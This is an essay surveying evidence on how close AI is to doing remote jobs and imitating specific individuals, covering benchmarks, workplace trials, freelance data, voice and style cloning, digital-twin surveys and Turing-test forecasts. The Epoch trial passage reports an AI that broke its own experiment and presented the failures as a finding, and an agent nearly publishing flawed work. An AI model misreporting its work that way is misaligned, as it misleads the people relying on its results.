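The odds of success on RLI projects (successes divided by failures) rose from about 0.026 at launch to 0.70 for Fable 5.2, doubling about every 2.6 months. If that pace continued, AI would complete 90% of these projects by late summer 2027 and 99% by mid-2028. These dates are rough and depend heavily on Fable 5.2. Ending the calculation with Opus 5.5, which came out in September, moves them to early 2028 and the end of 2028.

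Even a perfect substitute for a freelancer might not reach 99% on the RLI, because a second professional's work wouldn't always be as good as the first's. Conversely, an AI that reached 99% might still not be able to replace a freelancer, because remote workers usually have to talk to clients and colleagues, and the RLI excludes projects that require it. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, part of a series that grades AI tests, gives no verdict on the RLI for lack of information.

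Cost is another reason a passing score may not lead anyone to hire the AI. If every attempt by Fable 5 had used its full $150 budget, each accepted project would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. That is an upper limit, since the testers set the budget high enough that most attempts wouldn't reach it. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the most an accepted project could cost on the same budget is about $360. Someone would also have to check which deliveries were good.

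### GDPval, and how both results can be right

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience based the tasks on their own work, and each task takes an expert about seven hours. Other experts in the field then compare an AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the one they prefer.

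At first the best models were only approaching the professionals' quality. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports that by December 2025, GPT-5.2 had a win rate of 70.9% against them. Later results mostly compare AI models with each other. OpenAI now uses a successor, GDPval v2, which has longer assignments in fields such as consulting, finance and design. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than its predecessor. That is evidence of progress since GPT-5.2, but it can't be converted into a win rate against people.

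The bathroom project shows how an AI could do well on GDPval and badly on the RLI. The client supplied a scanned property plan and eleven other files, including photos and measurements. The freelancer had to produce a clean floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts and realistic pictures of the new bathroom. A GDPval-style task might ask for the floor plan alone and specify exactly what it should contain.

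Suppose an architect compares two such plans and prefers the AI's because it is easier to read and the other has worse faults. If one wall in the AI's plan is ten centimetres too short, a client about to order tiles would still send it back. So the AI might win 70% of comparisons on single pieces of work but produce something usable only 60% of the time. If a project has five such pieces, and success on each is independent, all five would be usable about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). The AI also has to keep the pieces consistent, which a test of single pieces doesn't measure.

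In this example, the number of pieces matters more than the difference between "preferred" and "accepted". Even with a 70% chance of success on each piece, the AI would complete only 17% of projects. The two standards are also closer than they sound, because RLI reviewers compare the AI's work with a professional's too.

The two tests also cover different kinds of work. The RLI contains a lot of 3D modelling, animation and audio, which most office workers never do. A model can therefore improve a lot on one test and not the other. Fable 5.2's score on the RLI is nearly twice that of Opus 5.5. But on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, which ranks models against each other on GDPval tasks, Opus 5.5 is slightly ahead, with 1,866 points to Fable 5.2's 1,830, a difference within the margin of error.

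Neither test comes very close to covering a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both to go along with real usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to mean that AI can do a digital profession from end to end. An accountant, for example, may have to work out what the task is from a box of records. The data company Surge AI tests this with 50 tax assignments spanning 1,789 files. In these assignments, an AI has to notice issues the client has overlooked. According to Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, meets at least 95% of the requirements in 10.8% of attempts.

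### Epoch AI tries to automate its own staff

In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, chose three tasks from his own job and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each one. He describes the results in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) and forecasts when AI will produce work that he would use.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance by the end of 2026 | 50% chance by |
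|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website for an economic model | It worked, but many results were wrong and some features were missing | 10% | Late 2027 or early 2028 |
| Analyse data and write an article about it, with two rounds of comments | So many small errors that he would rather start again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy an article from Google Docs to a newsletter and a website | It copied the main text to the newsletter but invented the footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

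The order is surprising because Ho finds writing the article easier than building the website, and the third task is two hours of tedious copying. One agent couldn't copy and paste the whole document, so it began scrolling down the page and reading screenshots. Another moved the cursor over the "publish" button while the footnotes were still wrong, and Ho feared it would send the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

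AI has become much better at using ordinary software since then. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a new model and updated software together completed website tasks 1.9 times as fast as the previous combination, and Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% on the offline set of OSWorld 2.1, which tests whether AI can operate a computer. So Ho's forecast for the third task may be too cautious.

He expected that in 2029 AI would be more likely than not to manage all three tasks, but he didn't conclude that he would lose his job then. The tasks aren't the hardest parts of his work, and when AI takes over one part of a job, people spend more time on the rest. If AI could write good questions for a podcast, for instance, the hard part would be asking good follow-up questions during the recording. He expects AI to do large parts of his job between 2027 and 2029 and all of it a handful of years later. He thinks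 forecasts that reduce a job to one task will usually be too early.

This is a good argument against using the RLI or GDPval to predict when whole jobs will be automated. It is less clear that the remaining parts of those jobs will take years to automate. If AI improves at most kinds of work at once, it may already be good at the next part by the time that part becomes the bottleneck.

In October 2026 Epoch AI repeated the exercise with more of its own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a trial of six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff judged the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. But a manager would have rejected every piece of work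 or sent it back for changes.

Some mistakes were serious. While running a small experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra capped their output length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models. An experienced researcher would probably have suspected the set-up first. The models being trialled did better on clearly defined work such as coding, and worse when they had to use judgement or pick up a house style from examples.

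The 65% is hard to compare over time because Hong and colleagues dropped one task that AI could already do. Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If they keep removing tasks once AI can do them, the average for the remaining tasks could stay flat while AI takes over more of the work.

Newer models haven't changed this conclusion so far. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees. The graders are best placed to know what their own jobs require, though they may be harder to please than Upwork clients. Still, Fable 5.2's failure here is a reason not to treat its 41.3% on the RLI as a measure of how well it could do an employee's job. A freelancer gets a brief and a set of files, while an employee has to know how the organisation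 likes things done.

### Sudden surges or a rising tide

MIT FutureTech's April 2026 announcement, *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake*, presents METR's results as evidence that AI's abilities arrive in surges, in which AI goes from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding in just a few years. A job that looks safe now could then be automated within a few years, whereas workers and forecasters should see the change coming if abilities rise gradually everywhere.

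*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on more than 6,000 tasks from the US government's database of occupations, all text-based and of a kind that a language model could attempt. Experienced workers gave more than 60,000 ratings of the AI's output. The July version finds that AI has mostly improved continuously and across a broad range of tasks at once, with little evidence of surges.

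The disagreement with METR is smaller than it sounds, since even METR's results imply a fairly slow change. On METR's curve, the number of times the time horizon must double for success at tasks of a given length to rise from 10% to 90% is

2 × log₂(9) / β

where β is the steepness of the curve. With the value of 0.58 that fits Claude Opus 4.5's results, this is about 11 doublings, or a little over three years at the latest rate of 3.6 months each. A more gradual rise would take longer. For example, β might be half as large while the time horizon kept doubling at the same rate. The dates below are for tasks that AI completes half the time in November 2026.

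| Success rate | With METR's curve | With a curve half as steep |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |
| 99% | Spring 2030 | Autumn 2033 |

The second column of dates is only an illustration, because the figure of one half is invented. It shows why a rising tide makes the date for "any remote job" later than the date for "most remote tasks". AI would become useful for nearly everything fairly soon, but would take years longer to become reliable enough to work unsupervised.

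The RLI offers some support for the idea of a tide. When the Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long they took a freelancer, AI did about as well on long projects as on short ones, or slightly better. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music or test a fast-moving game. So for this kind of work, a project's length is a poor guide to when AI will be able to do it.

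Yet the RLI's latest result looks like a surge, with the automation rate rising from 17.9% for Fable 5.1 to 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Gradual progress on the parts of a project can produce a jump like this. If a project has five independent parts and all of them must succeed, 17.9% corresponds to success on about 71% of the parts, and 41.3% to about 84%. The same may happen with jobs, which consist of many tasks. A worker who watched AI improve steadily at each task might still be surprised by how quickly it became able to do all of them. The MIT study covers single text tasks, so it can't rule this out.

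### AI in use

Widespread use is weaker evidence of ability than any of these trials. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that about 53% of the population adopted generative AI within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. That figure includes people who use it only casually, such as for recipes. Even at work, a person may use AI all day because it helps with every task, though it can't finish any of them alone.

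Agents that work alone for long periods are closer to a drop-in remote worker. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can continue loosely defined engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand other agents. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model took 30 hours to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. This would presumably take people much longer than the several weeks that Aschenbrenner had in mind, so the length of a project is no longer an obstacle in itself. But a proof is much easier to check than most office work.

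Ethan Mollick told Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. According to *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing, the model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments are planning. It read the public agendas of 201 governments to produce the first issues, and wrote a marketing plan.

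This is impressive evidence that AI can plan and build a product from one vague instruction, but it doesn't show that AI can run a business, which would require finding customers and keeping them for a year. Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI, defining AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. His definition explicitly excludes dealing with other people, and he notes that using a computer is only one task among many in most real jobs.

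The freelance market provides a different kind of test, because clients can replace a person by not posting a job. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through about 2.26 million contracts from 2021 to March 2026. In the kinds of work most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. Freelancers' education, experience and ratings also became worse predictors of who would be hired, while their hourly rates became a better one. This may mean that clients care less about who does the work, which would suggest that AI has narrowed the gap between average and good freelancers.

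Other figures from Upwork are more dramatic. According to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), the company told investors that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. Writing projects fell by 32% in 2025 and translation projects by 20%. Entry-level projects fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026. But the whole market shrank by 19.1% in that period, so entry-level projects fell by only about 13% relative to the market, and AI may not have caused the general decline.

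These figures are some evidence that AI can do small jobs, since clients who stop paying for translations may have decided that AI's version is good enough. But AI still fails more often than it succeeds in the RLI, where at least half of the projects also cost less than $500. Clients may accept worse work when it is nearly free, or they may have given up on the project altogether.

AI has also created freelance work. Huxiu reports that contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year while the average payment fell by 13%, so total spending on them grew by about 65%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that projects involving AI have larger budgets and take more hours. Both results can hold if AI projects pay more than other projects but less than they did a year earlier.

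Outside freelancing, the effects are harder to see. Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites figures from the employment firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, in which companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. These figures rely on the companies' own explanations. A company that hired too many people, or wants to spend the money on data centres instead, may prefer to blame AI, while others may replace workers with AI without saying so.

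If AI were already doing a large share of employees' work, companies should be producing more per worker. Linford (2026), in *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage*, reports that the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo found flat profit margins and flat inflation-adjusted revenue per worker among 493 large companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. This is good evidence that AI hasn't yet transformed most large companies. It is much weaker evidence of what AI can do, because Fable 5.2 had not been released when the figures came out, and few companies reorganise their work within months of a new model.

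## Experiments in imitating particular people

Experiments on digital twins compare AI output with one person's real voice, writing or answers, whereas the trials on paid work tested whether a client or manager would accept the work. The scores mean little without a ceiling (how well the person matches themselves) and a floor (how well an imitation scores when it is made with no information about them).

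### Voices

In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) played pairs of recordings to 1,290 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. The voices belonged to 100 public figures in the United States, and the recordings averaged about 12 seconds. In some pairs, the second recording was a clone that a commercial text-to-speech system had made from a real recording.

| Second recording | "Same person" responses |
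|---|---|
| Another part of the same recording | 91% |
| Same speaker, different recording | 69% |
| Clone of the same speaker | 59% |
| Clone of a different speaker | 27% |
| Different speaker | 26% |

Listeners matched the clones to the real speaker 59% of the time, compared with 69% for two genuine recordings of the same person. They matched recordings of different speakers 26% of the time, which is a fair floor because the different speakers shared the first speaker's gender, age group and broad type of accent. On this scale, the clones got about three-quarters of the way from a similar-sounding stranger to the real person. Some clones were much worse than others, and for about a quarter of the cloned recordings, most listeners thought they were hearing someone else.

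In 78% of the judgements, the listener could not identify the first speaker, so the experiment mostly didn't test whether a clone would fool people who know the person. People who know a voice are less likely to mistake two recordings of it for two different people, so they might accept a clone despite small differences, but they might also notice a wrong intonation that a stranger would miss.

In an earlier test, people took a voice clone for the real speaker more often, in about four cases out of five (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025, *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*). When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they recognised the AI voices only about 60% of the time. The two experiments used different recordings and listeners, so the lower figure from 2026 doesn't mean that clones have become worse.

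In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) tested whether cloned voices seem more human than real ones, as some AI-generated faces do, and found that they don't yet. Tang and Groh point out that a clone nobody can tell from a real recording may still not sound like the person it imitates.

Software and people also disagree about this. Tang and Groh tested eleven speech models, and the best explained only 61% of the explainable variation in listeners' judgements. A bank's voice-recognition system might therefore accept a cloned voice that the customer's family would reject.

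Video is harder to assess in the same way because the collections of fake video that Tang and Groh list, such as FakeAVCeleb and DeepSpeak, include no human judgements. They only label each clip as real or synthetic, which is useful for training detectors but doesn't show whether a person's colleagues would accept the imitation.

### Writing style

In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could imitate 400 ordinary writers. They gave each model five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by the same person, and asked it to write that text in the person's style. They then checked the results with programs trained to recognise authors. One kind predicted whether the AI's version and the original had the same author. Another listed the five most likely authors out of the 50 to 150 in each collection.

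The researchers also gave some models only the summary, which shows how much of the score comes from the subject matter. The figures below are for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the better imitators.

| Kind of writing | Same author, with samples | Same author, without samples | In the top five, with samples | In the top five, without samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 97% | 94% | 92% | 88% |
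| Emails | 96% | 86% | 60% | 29% |
| Reddit posts | 66% | 53% | 36% | 19% |
| Blogs | 21% | 10% | 44% | 20% |

The 97% for news is weak evidence of imitation, because the model scored 94% without seeing any of the journalist's writing. Journalists tend to cover their own subjects, so an article's subject helps identify its author. Writing samples helped much more with emails, doubling the share of texts for which the right author was in the top five. On blogs, where people write more freely, the model usually failed to pass as the same author. Giving models ten samples instead of two made little difference.

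Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested how well newer models could imitate Amazon reviewers. They chose the 100 people with the most consistent styles from a pool of 2,144, gave each model three of a person's reviews, and asked for a new one about a different kind of product. A program measured how much the new review differed in style from the samples. An imitation counted as successful if the difference was below the cut-off that best separates pairs of reviews by the same person from pairs by different people.

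Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2.5% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro reached 32.5%, but largely by copying. With a simple prompt, its reviews contained 743 sentences that exactly matched ones in the samples, compared with 58 matches between the reviewers' own texts. Gemini reused one reviewer's sentence complaining about how hard it was to persuade a company to add a feature, and replaced the company's name with "the developers". Telling it not to copy reduced the exact matches only to 690.

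These results probably overstate how well the method would work on most people, since writers with a consistent style were the easiest to imitate. But the models are about a year old, and the method was simple because Gupta and Ishihara wanted to know what an unskilled fraudster could do. They cite another experiment in which more elaborate attacks fooled authorship tests up to 78% of the time.

Training a model on one writer's work makes a large difference to how well it imitates that writer. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked AI models and writers trained at leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 prize-winning authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. Readers saw one passage by a person and one by an AI, without knowing which was which, and chose the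 one closer to the author's style.

When the AI had only instructions and a few examples, readers with the same training as the writers strongly preferred the human imitations. The published odds imply they chose the AI's version about 29% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT, training it further on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time. After that, the same readers chose the AI's version 74% of the time, and general readers chose it 80% of the time. A program for detecting AI text caught 97% of the earlier AI passages but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned AI. The median cost was $81 per author.

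Readers compared the model's imitation with a trained writer's, though, not with Atwood's own writing. The experiment shows that a fine-tuned model can copy a novelist's style better than a trained writer can, but not that readers would mistake its work for the novelist's. The passages were also short, so the experiment didn't test whether a model can sustain the imitation over a whole book.

Fine-tuning may explain most of the difference between the results for the novelists and the Amazon reviewers, although the judges also differed. A fraudster with three of someone's emails has about as little text to work from as Gupta and Ishihara's models had, while a firm with thirty years of an engineer's reports has an amount closer to what Chakrabarty and colleagues used. Chakrabarty and colleagues found no clear link between the amount of text and the quality of the imitation, but even their least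 productive author had published books, so it is unclear how little text would be enough.

### A model of a philosopher

A model can imitate someone's writing style and still get their opinions wrong. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing whether a model can imitate a person's thinking. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett, a philosopher known for his theories of consciousness. They then asked Dennett himself ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model. Participants tried to pick Dennett's answer out of the five.

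Experts on Dennett succeeded 51% of the time and readers of philosophy blogs 48%, compared with 20% for guessing. The model was already old when the results came out.

However, the experts had to pick Dennett's answer out of five, four of which were the model's. They did so 51% of the time, which made them about 4.2 times as likely to pick his answer as any one of the model's, on average. If that ratio held when they saw his answer and only one of the model's, they would pick his about 81% of the time (4.2 / 5.2).

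The model's answers also only had to be plausible, so it could win by defending a view that Dennett would have rejected, as long as it did so in a way that experts found typical of him. A current model would presumably do much better than GPT-3, but the experiment would be hard to repeat fairly because Dennett died in 2024 and his ten published answers may be in a new model's training data.

### Answers and choices

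Predicting a person's answers is a stricter test, because a plausible answer counts only if the person gave it. The best-known attempt is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer as that person would.

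The participants and their agents answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. Two weeks later the participants answered them again. People don't always repeat themselves, so Park and colleagues divided each agent's score by the person's self-consistency:

normalised accuracy = share of answers the agent matched / share of answers the person repeated

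On average, agents matched 68.85% of people's answers, and people repeated 81.25% of their own. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a score of 0.85, so the score is relative to people's own consistency and is higher than the share of answers the agents matched. Agents given only a person's age, gender, race and politics scored 0.71, so the two-hour interview added 0.14.

This score has an upper limit but no baseline for comparison. In a late-2026 revision, Park and colleagues repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5 and reported the results of predicting the most common answer to every question. The last two columns below are calculated from their averages.

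| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched | Divided by self-consistency | Distance from floor to ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, the same for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

A method that uses no information about individuals scores 0.75. The best agents' score of 0.92 is a substantial improvement, and it means they captured about two-thirds of what could be learned about individuals, since 0.92 is about two-thirds of the way from 0.75 to 1.

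The interview-based agents improved only from 68.85% to 69.4% between the two versions, although the second used Opus 5.5, which is far more capable than the original experiment's GPT-4o. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers made the later test somewhat harder by removing 27 questions that overlapped with the interview. In 2024, agents based on interviews beat those based on survey answers, but in the revision the two did equally well, and agents based on both scored about three points higher. More information about the person thus seems to have helped more than a better model.

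The model could find the answers to about one question in ten directly in the interview transcripts and had a basis for inferring another four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Removing 80% of the transcript lowered the match only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so most of the benefit came from a few basic facts and attitudes that recur throughout a conversation.

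Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, but made the revisions afterwards.

### Why a twin can match a person's answers and still miss the individual

A large study at Columbia Business School, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), seems to contradict these results. Its participants came from Twin-2K-500, a dataset that Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built by asking over 2,000 Americans more than 500 questions each. Peng and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's earlier answers and had it play that person in 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. They compared these digital twins with the real participants on 164 outcomes.

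The correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's answers averaged only about 0.2. A correlation of 1 would mean that the twins' answers rose and fell from person to person exactly in line with the real ones, and 0 would mean no such relationship. If the answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.2 means that comparing two twins' answers correctly predicts which of the two people will give the higher answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

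Yet the same twins had an accuracy of 0.748. Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as one minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. If a twin says 4 and the person says 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, the gap is one-sixth of the range and the accuracy is 0.83. In the earlier Twin-2K-500 study, people repeated their own answers with an accuracy of 0.817. Dividing the twins' accuracy by that figure gives a score of 0.92, as high as that of Park and colleagues' best agents. But random answers had an accuracy of 0.629, so they would score 0.77 on the same measure.

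The two measures give different results because people share many of their answers. A twin that always gives the majority answer can match most people, but it can't predict who will disagree, so its correlation is zero.

Giving twins more information about people can also improve the correlation without improving accuracy. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only the two people's demographics might predict 3 for both. Twins given all of the people's earlier answers might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but the second pair puts the two people in the right order. On the real question behind this example, the extra information raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

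Park and colleagues also reported much higher correlations in 2024, but they calculated them differently. They compared answers across questions for each person, whereas Peng and colleagues compared answers across people for each question. A twin that always gives the typical American answer can score well on the first measure, because its answers reflect which statements most people accept, but it wouldn't on the second, because it gives everyone the same answer.

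Part of the shortfall comes from noise in people's own answers. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that this noise limits how closely any twin can match them. In standard measurement theory, if people's answers on two occasions correlate at 0.64, even a twin that predicted each person's true average exactly would correlate with their answers at only 0.8, the square root of 0.64. Noise alone would lower the correlation to 0.2 only if answers were almost random.

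The twins also stayed too close to the model's default answers. Peng and colleagues created a blank twin that received no information about anyone. The full twins' answers differed from the blank twin's by an average of 0.175 of the scale, and from those of the people they imitated by 0.252. The twins' answers varied less than real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins also correctly answered factual questions that the people they imitated got wrong, and they under-reported how much those people used Netflix and TikTok.

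Later work has overturned some of this, at least for social surveys. In the 2026 revision, agents given only demographics agreed with a blank agent 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time, much as Peng and colleagues had found. Agents given interviews and survey answers agreed with the blank agent 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. So with enough information, the agents were more like the individual than like the model's version of an average American.

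It isn't clear that a better model was the reason. Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. None beat a version of GPT-4.1 with less random output, which reached 0.232. The kind of question probably matters more. The General Social Survey asks about religion, politics and family life, which people discuss at length in an interview, while many of the Columbia studies asked about situations that the participants had never described.

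Choices with money at stake were even harder to predict. Park and colleagues' participants played five economic games for real money, making choices such as how much of a sum to share with a stranger. Agents given both a two-hour interview and answers to a long questionnaire had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than the 0.28 from predicting the group's average choice for everyone. When people repeated the games two weeks later, their own choices differed by an average of 0.21. The agents tended to choose whatever would earn the most, which people often don't do.

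### Doing a person's work

None of these experiments tested whether a twin could do the job of the person it imitated. Peng and colleagues mention negotiating or working on a person's behalf as a possible use of twins, but they did not test it. Even for conversation, *InterviewSim* (2026), which simulates real people from their public interviews, notes that the field lacks datasets and agreed tests for doing this at scale.

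The most promising evidence is earlier work, cited by Park and colleagues, in which a model used a record of someone's everyday computer use to predict their later behaviour, and its confidence matched how often it was right. Such a record shows what a person does rather than what they say about themselves in an interview, and the results of the economic games suggest that this difference matters. Employers already hold much of this material in emails, documents and edits. But predicting what someone will do at a computer is easier than doing it as well as they would.

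A firm could test a twin of its retired engineer with drawings she reviewed but the model has never seen. Suppose she would raise 80% of the same objections if she reviewed them again, and another competent engineer would raise 50% of them. If the twin raises 65%, it has captured half of what is distinctive about her judgement. Without the other engineer's score, the firm might conclude that the twin was 81% as good as her (65 / 80), when most of that score reflected ordinary engineering skill.

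Some of the Columbia twins' faults would matter more than others here. A firm might be glad if the twin didn't repeat the engineer's arithmetical mistakes. The twin's tendency to drift towards the model's default answer would be more serious, because it would weaken her unusual caution about corrosion. Epoch AI found a related weakness when it tested models on its own staff's work. The models did worse when they had to pick up a house style from examples.

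### Passing the ordinary Turing test

AI has done much better at the ordinary Turing test, which requires no knowledge of any individual. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges talk to a person and a machine at once for five minutes, then decide which was the person. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona. They picked Llama 3.1, given the same instructions, 56% of the time. They picked GPT-4o, which wasn't given a persona, 21% of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

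*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a similar test in Finland, where the researchers expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. In 36 games, judges ended up right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The model passed by the criterion the researchers had set in advance, but 36 games are too few to rule out that judges had a modest ability to spot the machine.

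In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) dispute that AI has passed the Turing test. They followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could, and only one participant mistook the machine for the human. But they tested GPT-4, an older model than GPT-4.5, so the result may reflect the model as much as the stricter rules. Jones and Bergen's judges also easily identified GPT-4o as the machine.

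The persona helps explain why the ordinary test is easier than imitating a particular person. The AI can play anyone it can make believable, and the judge has never met that character, so can't check the answers. A twin of the retired engineer has to answer as she would. A former colleague could ask why she once rejected a joint on a bridge they both worked on, and the twin would fail if it gave a fluent, completely human answer that wasn't her reason.

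## Forecasts of when AI could stand in for a particular person

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers when AI will be able to imitate a particular person, but only in music. One of the 39 tasks in its surveys is to produce a song that experienced listeners can't distinguish from a new song by a specific artist, such as Taylor Swift. Other forecasts are less closely related. People have bet on when a machine will pass for a human, though not for a particular one, and experts have estimated when a computer will have conscious experiences, which it might have without copying anyone.

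### A new song by Taylor Swift

In 2016, the 41 researchers who received the song question collectively gave AI a 50% chance of managing it within 10.8 years, or by about 2027. In 2023, about 250 people received it, and Grace and colleagues report that they collectively gave a 50% chance by 2028. The date from the 2022 survey appears on a chart, but Grace and colleagues don't state the number. In one version of the question, respondents expected a wait about 2.4 years shorter in 2023 than in 2022, which would put the 2022 date at roughly 2029 or 2030. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so opinion may not have changed.

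The date for imitating a particular artist therefore moved by no more than a few years between 2016 and 2023, while the date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier. In 2016 researchers also expected the imitation slightly sooner than an original song good enough for the US Top 40, which they put 11.4 years away. They apparently didn't think imitating one artist was much harder than writing a hit. It may even be easier, because the model has the artist's existing songs as examples.

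It is hard to tell whether the forecast has already come true. AI Impacts counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year, whether or not it chooses to, so the forecast could be correct without anyone releasing such a song. Commercial services such as Suno already turn a short written description into a complete song with vocals. In experiments, cloned voices and fine-tuned models have imitated speakers and novelists fairly well. A leading lab could plausibly already combine these abilities to imitate a singer.

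For a proper test, the artist would have to supply an unreleased song to compare with the AI's, because experienced listeners know the existing ones. Even a clear pass would show only that AI can copy a voice and a style for a few minutes. Listeners can't ask a song questions, and its lyrics can be about almost any subject. The artist is also among the best-documented people in the world, so the result would be weak evidence of how well AI could imitate someone who left behind only emails.

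### Bets on the Turing test

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Under the terms of *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), $20,000 goes to a charity of the winner's choice, and the judges communicate with the contestants only by text. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) requires at least three trials per session, and in each trial the judges hold a set of interviews and then vote.

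Forecasters disagree about how likely Kurzweil is to win his bet with Mitchell Kapor. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked Metaculus users about the bet, and in October 2025 they gave AI an 85% chance of passing in time. On Manifold, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* put his chance at 60% in July 2025. That November, Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* listed a related market at 52%.

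Some of the disagreement may be about the contest rather than AI. The July market pays out only if the foundation that runs the bet announces a winner. A commenter on Manifold's *AGI When?* argued that nobody will train an AI to lie as much as the test requires, so by the letter of the rules Kurzweil should lose. The commenter thought one of the two men might concede instead, for example if Kapor decided that AI was clever enough to pass but too honest to try. The commenter probably overstates the problem, since Jones and Bergen got GPT-4.5 to pass for human in short conversations just by telling it to adopt a persona. But someone still has to enter a suitable AI in the contest.

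Forecasts for similar tests also differ by a few years. In October 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus (2022) for a long, informed and adversarial Turing test was May 2029, and the middle half of the forecast ran from November 2026 to October 2033. In December 2025, the expected year on Manifold for a high-quality adversarial test was 2032. The dates may differ partly because Manifold's is a mean and Metaculus's is a median.

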